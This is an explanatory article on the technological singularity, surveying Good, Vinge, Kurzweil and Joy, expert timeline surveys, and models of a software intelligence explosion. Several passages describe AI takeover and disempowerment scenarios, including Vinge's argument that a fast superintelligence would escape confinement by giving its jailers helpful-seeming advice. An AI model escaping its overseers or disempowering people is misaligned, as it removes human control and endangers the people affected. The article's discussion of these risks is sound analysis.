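# Would a world after the technological singularity leave room for humans? What experts predict and why they disagree

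## What is a singularity, and what would it mean to leave humans room?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass people in every kind of thinking and technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers were the first to discuss it, and computer scientists, economists and the heads of technology companies discuss it now. Most of them argue about whether and when it will happen, but from the beginning some have also asked what would happen to the people alive at the time. Their answers range from extinction to a golden age.

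In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, which is surrounded by the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light disappears from view. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which accelerating technical progress seemed to be heading for a singularity, after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

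In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea of a singularity, which is older than the word, to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and he expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or sooner. Fisher and Severini also find nine overlapping theories of the singularity in the current literature. Three of these have had most of the influence, and a reader who confuses them will misread much of what experts predict.

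### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician Irving John Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. A passage from his later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), became the standard statement of the idea (reprinted on the quotation site organism.earth). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Human intelligence would soon lag far behind, and the first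 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The site's version, like many others, leaves out the condition at the end of Good's sentence: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The fate of humans depends on that condition, and Good acknowledged this. In 1959 he had written that the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Yet the abstract of the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He seems to have believed both that people needed the machine to survive and that it might wipe them out. Good left open the mathematical question of whether the loop would speed up or whether the problems would get harder faster than the machines got smarter.

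Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its second meaning. The earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* comes from a short piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in which he compared the change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He was concerned partly as a writer of fiction. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, because otherwise the world would have moved beyond anything a reader could follow. In 2001, Vinge explained that von Neumann had thought progress in general would become so advanced as to be unknowable, whereas he himself meant that technology would create something smarter than people, and that the creative impetus would then no longer come from them.

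In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA symposium ten years after his *Omni* article, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that shortly after "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. An intelligence explosion is only one way to reach it. He argues mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace people as people outpace animals.

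Vinge also rejected Good's condition. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would eventually give them helpful advice that also allowed it to escape. Building rules into it would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competitors would build the version without them.

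If models fail at the singularity, nobody can say what happens to people afterward. Vinge said in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", but his 1993 paper had already described what might follow at some length. One possibility is physical extinction. Another, which he found possibly worse, is a world where minds of roughly human ability survive only as components, with a one-sided dedication that would count as madness today. In the best case, people become their own successors, and those who decline to change are treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, since a weak chess player can foresee that a champion will win without foreseeing the champion's moves. Similarly, it may be possible to forecast who holds power after a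 singularity even if daily life can't be forecast, though such forecasts, including Vinge's, remain shaky.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term differently in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He generalises from the steady improvement of computer chips. He concedes that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that each one builds on those before it and climbs more steeply, so the whole succession follows a lasting exponential. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns. Fisher and Severini recount that he extends the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects the singularity, which he describes as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Many critics have called this a religion presented as science.

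In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, divided the debate into three views for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The forum LessWrong associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively. The three views conflict in places. Kurzweil's argument depends on smooth curves that a forecaster can extend past the singularity, but Vinge denies that anyone can do this. Good's feedback loop would produce a jump that does not appear in past trends.

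Good and Kurzweil also disagree about people. Good treats humans and machines as separate parties, one of which must control the other. In Kurzweil's account the two eventually merge, and he regards the resulting intelligence as a continuation of human civilisation, so the question of whether machines would leave people room hardly arises. This difference also matters for interpreting recent announcements. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. That is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word and is not a claim that the human era had ended.

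### Measures of machine ability

There is no agreed test for whether the singularity has happened, so surveys and forecasts mostly focus on machines with a specified level of ability. Three terms recur in them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosest of the three, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Fisher and Severini say they have no very precise definition in mind and mean AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. "A range", "most" and "all" differ widely, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies which tasks count.

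AI Impacts, a research group, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys of AI researchers to mean the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that drafted flawless contracts at ten times a lawyer's fee would not meet this definition. AI Impacts asks separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

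Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human sort of mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He thought that most people wrongly pictured superintelligence as the weak kind. As an illustration, he doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

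None of these levels is itself a singularity. The world could reach HLMI and still change at a pace that people could follow, though with difficulty.

### Four questions about room for humans

"Would there be room for humans?" sounds like one question. It is at least four, and they concern survival, livelihood, control and purpose.

Survival can refer to the human species or to most individual people. The species could continue even if most people now living, or their descendants, did not survive.

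Livelihood means that people could support themselves through wages, property or reliable payments. Food and shelter that someone could withdraw at any time would keep a person alive but would not be a livelihood.

Control concerns whether people would make any decisions that mattered, above all about their own future. Researchers call the lasting loss of that influence disempowerment, which may or may not involve deaths.

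Purpose is whether people would have anything worth doing once machines could do everything better. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because one person may be fulfilled by a hobby that another finds humiliating.

People could keep a livelihood after losing control of their society. Suppose that in a rich country machines do all the work and every citizen owns shares that pay more than he or she can spend. No citizen votes, sits on a court or commands soldiers, and either a small ruling group or the machines decide all public matters. Citizens control nothing beyond their own households. Many might still live well, bringing up children or studying music, but those who need other people to depend on them would do worse. Their wealth is also less secure than it looks, because the shares pay only as long as whoever rules honours them, and citizens without control have no means of defending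 their livelihood.

Suppose instead that machines use most of the planet for their own ends and leave ten thousand people on an island reserve, where they fish, farm and elect a council. The species has survived, but nearly everyone else is gone. The islanders support themselves at a low standard of living. Their council decides fishing rights but has no say over whether the island will still be there in fifty years. The islanders may well have a greater sense of purpose than the shareholders, because their neighbours need the work they do.

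Neither place is better than the other in every respect, and both would count as good outcomes in a survey about extinction alone. An expert who gives humanity a ninety per cent chance of survival may expect the shareholders' country, the island or something much better than either.

### From *Mind Children* to "Why the future doesn't need us"

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did much to turn these possibilities into a public worry, though he was not especially worried himself. In *Mind Children* (1988), he projected the growth of computing power up to and past the human level, and expected intelligent machines to leave biological people behind. As the title suggests, he saw the machines as humanity's offspring, so the prospect of their outlasting us did not trouble him much. Vinge relied on the book for his hardware trends but was more worried about the outcome.

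Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger readership. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes meeting Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and receiving part of his forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Although Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane, he thought the argument in the passage deserved an answer.

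It supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people accept machine decisions because these bring better results. Without any handover or seizure of power, society grows too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Researchers now call such a process gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from a takeover, in which AI systems take control against people's will. In the second outcome, humans keep control, but only a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest, and a humane one might reduce the birth rate. A soft-hearted elite would feed everyone and find each person a wholesome hobby, leaving them with the status of domestic animals, perhaps happy but not free.

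Joy found the threat to livelihood in Moravec's later book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people, without malice. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up their prices until people could no longer afford to live. He added that no market is completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and keep human populations in high style, perhaps for a long while. This exception makes livelihood depend on control, as in the country of shareholders, since it holds only while human governments can still tax robot industries.

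Joy's own argument was about replication. A bomb goes off once, whereas a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself, and small groups might build one from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He considered defensive shields but judged them either unworkable or as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for others, and the treaties that followed.

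Vinge had rejected that remedy seven years earlier. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such an advantage in trade, war or even art that banning it only ensures that someone else develops it first. Joy's precedent only partly answers this objection, because armies could give up germ weapons without giving up a source of profit. Joy conceded that robotics and genetics were commercial fields, where inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale and companies would resist them.

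Other critics doubted the whole style of prediction. Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and the death of the city, while pessimists expected an apocalypse, and none of it happened. This argument against Joy is weaker than it sounds, because the predictions failed for different reasons. Household reactors were a bad idea that nobody had to prevent, whereas the governments that had nuclear missiles spent decades negotiating over how to avoid using them.

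## When do experts expect machines to outperform people at everything?

Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, but he also wrote in the same 1993 paper that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has not yet failed. Since *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. These are individual forecasts, but researchers have since surveyed large groups of people, whose answers range from the next few years to beyond the end of the century.

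The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Outside formal surveys, users of the website Metaculus post predictions and revise them as news comes in, the AI Futures Project models how fast AI improves, and the heads of AI companies announce dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that expert forecasts for AGI have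 moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term.

The last column of the table gives the year by which each group thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, unless otherwise noted.

| When | Who answered | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years (2023) |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI; the singularity | 2029; 2045 |
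| 2012–13 | 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts: authors at two AI conferences | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2061; 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts: 738 authors at two conferences | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2059 (2060 after reanalysis); 2164 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts: 2,778 authors at six venues | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2047; 2116 |
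| December 2024 | AI Impacts: 1,580 authors at six venues | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2042; 2098 |
| 2025 | Heads of leading AI companies | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |
| January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 80% ranges: 2027–2195 and 2028–2165 |
| Early 2026 | Prediction markets; models based on computing power | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
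| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | Machines could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: experts; superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus users | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |

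Much of the spread in dates comes from differences in what the surveys asked, shown in the third column. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions and a typical worker, whereas HLMI, the measure in the first AI Impacts survey, covers every task. The AI Impacts date is two decades later, but that doesn't necessarily mean researchers had lost confidence.

The first column matters too, because large surveys take a long time to be published. The 2026 review still treats the AI Impacts survey of October 2023 as the latest large one, and AI Impacts did not publish the answers from December 2024 until September 2026. A claim that researchers "now" expect HLMI by 2042 therefore relies on opinions from almost two years ago, which is a long time in this field.

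### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, tries to invite every author who has recently published at selected leading venues. She began with two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and added three conferences and a journal in 2023. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of her method, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who are especially worried about AI. She also offers respondents about $50 and sends many reminders.

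According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, the team sent invitations for the latest round to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15 per cent. Neither rate is unusual for a survey of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 per cent, but an expected rate of about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

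A low response rate distorts the result only if non-respondents think differently from respondents. In 2023 the team looked up details of many non-respondents to check this. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than other respondents. A full response would therefore probably have produced a somewhat earlier date.

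The shortage of staff from the leading laboratories is a bigger gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it includes too few of them because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the laboratories. Including too few laboratory staff therefore probably makes the survey's date later, although they have their own reasons for optimism about the product they build.

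Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, which can be a date few respondents would give themselves. Suppose that 55 of 100 researchers were almost certain of 2035 and the other 45 of 2100. The average curve would reach 50 per cent in 2035, but if eleven of the first group switched to 2100, the published date would move to 2100. Real opinions are less polarised than this but still vary enormously. The larger sample of 2023 made the estimate of the average more precise but did not reduce the disagreement.

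The form of the question also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half its respondents when the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put the even chance 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. One plausible cause is that asking about a 50-year period makes a wait that long seem normal.

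Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two answers seventeen years apart, and that gap is larger than the change in the date between any two consecutive surveys.

The recent shift toward earlier dates is still real. The expected year hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved thirteen years earlier. Adding new venues does not explain the jump, because authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Even the respondents who named probabilities, which led to later forecasts, expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than the whole sample had in 2022.

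Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks on both lists, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have revised their long-term forecasts much more than their short-term ones, which is a reason to put a wide margin of error on the long-term dates.

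Some of the task forecasts can already be compared with events. In 2023 the respondents thought it would take 22 years before AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the alarm in the profession. If top journals accept even a handful of the results, the 22-year forecast will have been too long by almost two decades. Mathematics may be a special case, because a machine can check its own work there, and the survey's forecast of 17 years for wiring a new house could still be about right.

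### Why tasks come in 2042 and jobs in 2098

In the latest survey, the researchers put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, over a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

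For both questions, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It assigns the questions at random, so the gap also doesn't arise from different kinds of researchers answering about tasks and jobs. In 2023, it received 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation.

For the HLMI question, respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question did not include this assumption, so a researcher who fears a great war could reasonably give a later date there. This difference can hardly explain the half-century gap between the forecasts unless researchers think such a disruption is very likely.

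The order of the questions probably matters more. People in the occupation group first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of a job that will be among the last to go, and finally say when all jobs will have gone. Having just pictured the hardest job, they can't consistently give a date for all jobs that is earlier than the date they expect for that one. The people who forecast HLMI aren't asked to picture the hardest task. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the jobs respondents most often named as the last to go were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare. Many of these computer scientists expected work like their own to outlast surgery and management.

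Respondents may also have interpreted "occupations" and "tasks" differently. While testing the questions, the team got the impression that people might picture physical work when they read about occupations but not tasks. Some respondents may also have answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the instruction. A job seems to vanish when an employer replaces the worker, which can be decades after a machine can first do the work.

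Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they entered it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because each projection covers a single area and the last part of the way may be the hardest.

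The most likely explanation for the gap is that most researchers have no settled view of events this remote and form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Neither date concerns how long people will keep their jobs, so the gap does not mean that researchers expect half a century in which machines can do everything and people still have jobs.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

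The institute surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, describes the panel, known as LEAP, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, people from AI companies and superforecasters. The institute also surveys members of the public for comparison. Many of the questions are about events that anyone can check within a few years, so the institute can eventually see who was right.

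That first report misstated one of its results. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid paths that AI might take up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would, when the time came, choose each path as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid path was 23 per cent, and the institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

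A predicted share of votes can't be read as a probability, because forecasters with very different beliefs can give the same number. A forecaster who is certain that 23 per cent of panelists will choose "rapid" answers 23, even if she sees no chance that the rapid path will win. Another forecaster thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that events will be so dramatic that every panelist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise none will. He also answers 23 if he gives his average expectation.

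Readers of the report noticed the problem, and one who writes under the name titotal did much to get it corrected. By December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid path. But the earlier version had already spread, and in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes a blog on technology, presented the figure as a 23 per cent chance.

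The institute asked about votes because "rapid progress" has no sharp definition, while votes can be counted in 2030 and the people who predicted them well can be rewarded. Critics also complained that even the slow path assumed a lot, including household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some panelists believed AI had already reached the level described in the slow path.

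The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80 per cent. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

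The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century, so its position is more cautious than the headline suggests. Someone who held the panel's median views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and an even chance by some time in the later 2050s. The AI Impacts researchers put HLMI at 2042, even though HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The difference in definitions therefore can't explain why the panel's date is later. The panel's broader membership may be part of the reason. The panel's date also depends on when AGI is recognised, and people tend to recognise an achievement some time after it happens.

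The panel has already underestimated short-term progress in software, as it seems to have done in mathematics. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long skilled people need for them. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 per cent success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that the experts had expected by December had arrived in under three weeks. However, software is only one kind of work, and a jump on one benchmark is weak evidence about the 2050s.

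The experts on the panel also disagreed deeply, which the median does not show. Wladawsky-Berger reports their estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most confident quarter of the experts gave it 81 per cent, and the least confident quarter gave it 30 per cent.

### Safety leaders, laboratories and forecasting sites

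People who work on the dangers of AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in the field asked participants when there would be an even chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The 59 participants who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

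The event closely resembles full automation of labour, for which AI researchers gave a date of 2098. Leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs must account for some of the difference, and several participants said that manual work made their dates later. The selection of participants probably accounts for more, because the organisers invited people who had made a career of preparing for AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to do that. Participants who gave earlier dates also had a slight tendency to give higher estimates of the risk.

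Wladawsky-Berger reports that leaders at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well ahead of the median expert on the LEAP panel. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a narrower goal than outperforming people at everything, and because a target is partly a plan, it is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain by it. However, the laboratories see their unreleased models months before anyone else does, and outsiders have lately tended to predict advances later than they happened.

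*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models that extrapolate computing power, in the 2030s. Forecasts depend heavily on how general AI is defined. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The later date is for a single system that must, among other things, pass a long Turing test against expert questioners and assemble a complicated model car. A system that couldn't assemble the car could still transform office work worldwide.

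All these dates are midpoints, and the uncertainty around them is much wider than the gaps between groups. The safety leaders' midpoints are close together, but that narrow range doesn't show how unsure each of the fifty-nine people is. Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, published their full ranges for superintelligence in January 2026. Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, but he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2195.

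## Would progress run away once machines do the research?

Knowing when human-level AI will arrive is not enough to predict how long superintelligence would take to follow. That depends on whether Good's feedback loop would speed up or slow down, a question Good did not settle. Economists have since reduced the question to a single number, which several groups have tried to estimate.

### The feedback loop

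The loop begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI software, meaning the algorithms, training data and methods used to build and run a model. Better software lets the same computer chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. They find further improvements, and the loop starts again. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last.

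Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. If r is 1.2, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double quality, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

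Each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. At r = 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
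| Fourth | 8.5 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| All five | 48 | 60 | 119 |

Five doublings make software 32 times better, which takes four years in the first case and almost ten in the last. If the acceleration in the first case never stopped, the doubling times would never add up to more than 110 months, so software would become infinitely good in a little over nine years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and no real process could complete it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that such a curve requires the time each generation of AI takes to produce its successor to shrink rapidly towards zero. If that time is always even a day, progress can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

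The model also leaves out much of what research involves. It assumes that AI has replaced human researchers completely, though a single task that only people can do might hold up all the others. It holds the supply of chips constant and ignores the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Some steps, such as training a large AI system, take months however many researchers, human or AI, are available. The model omits physical production too. AI could help design better chips, but factories take years to build, which is why most of the debate concerns software.

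### Estimates of r

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for an explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If software doubles more often than research effort does, r is above 1, and they concluded that it probably is. The two main obstacles they saw were the limited computing power for experiments and the months that each training run takes. They argued that neither would necessarily prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient.

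Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated the result. They started from AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They expected this alone to make software progress about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. After that, the pace rises if r is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. They let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and lowered it gradually as software approached its limits. They also allowed for researchers duplicating one another's work, which makes both acceleration and slowdown milder but doesn't change the threshold.

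In about 60 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the explosion fitted more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers, some of which are just restated assumptions. For instance, the probability of about 60 per cent that progress keeps accelerating follows directly from the range they chose for r.

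*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave the argument its most prominent backing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, co-wrote it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average of those values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

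They also estimate how large the automated workforce would be at the start. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly half a million of them on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

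The 17-month figure is less reliable than it looks. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. The averaged results also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect less than a doubling. If the rate only doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

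Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power grew quickly in the same years as the research workforce, so the estimates may count gains from having more chips as gains from better software. That would make the true r lower than estimated. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. The agreement between the three papers is weaker evidence than it might seem, since Davidson is an author of all of them.

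### The case against an explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

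The estimates of r already account for the first point, because progress can accelerate even as each researcher achieves less, provided the workforce grows fast enough. The second is harder to answer because it depends on the choice of scale. Each fixed gain in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same history can look linear in ratings and exponential in odds. There is no agreed scale for intelligence. Chan and colleagues say they don't know how a measure of software quality should weigh cheaper AI against cleverer AI, and without such a measure it is unclear exactly what r represents.

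In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argued that a system could be very good at a task without being good at improving its own ability to do it. He also argued that a machine could go on improving itself forever without getting very far. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, for example, their total never exceeds twice the first. Nobody could test how good AI was at improving AI in 2016, but companies have since begun using it for that purpose, so the question can now be tested.

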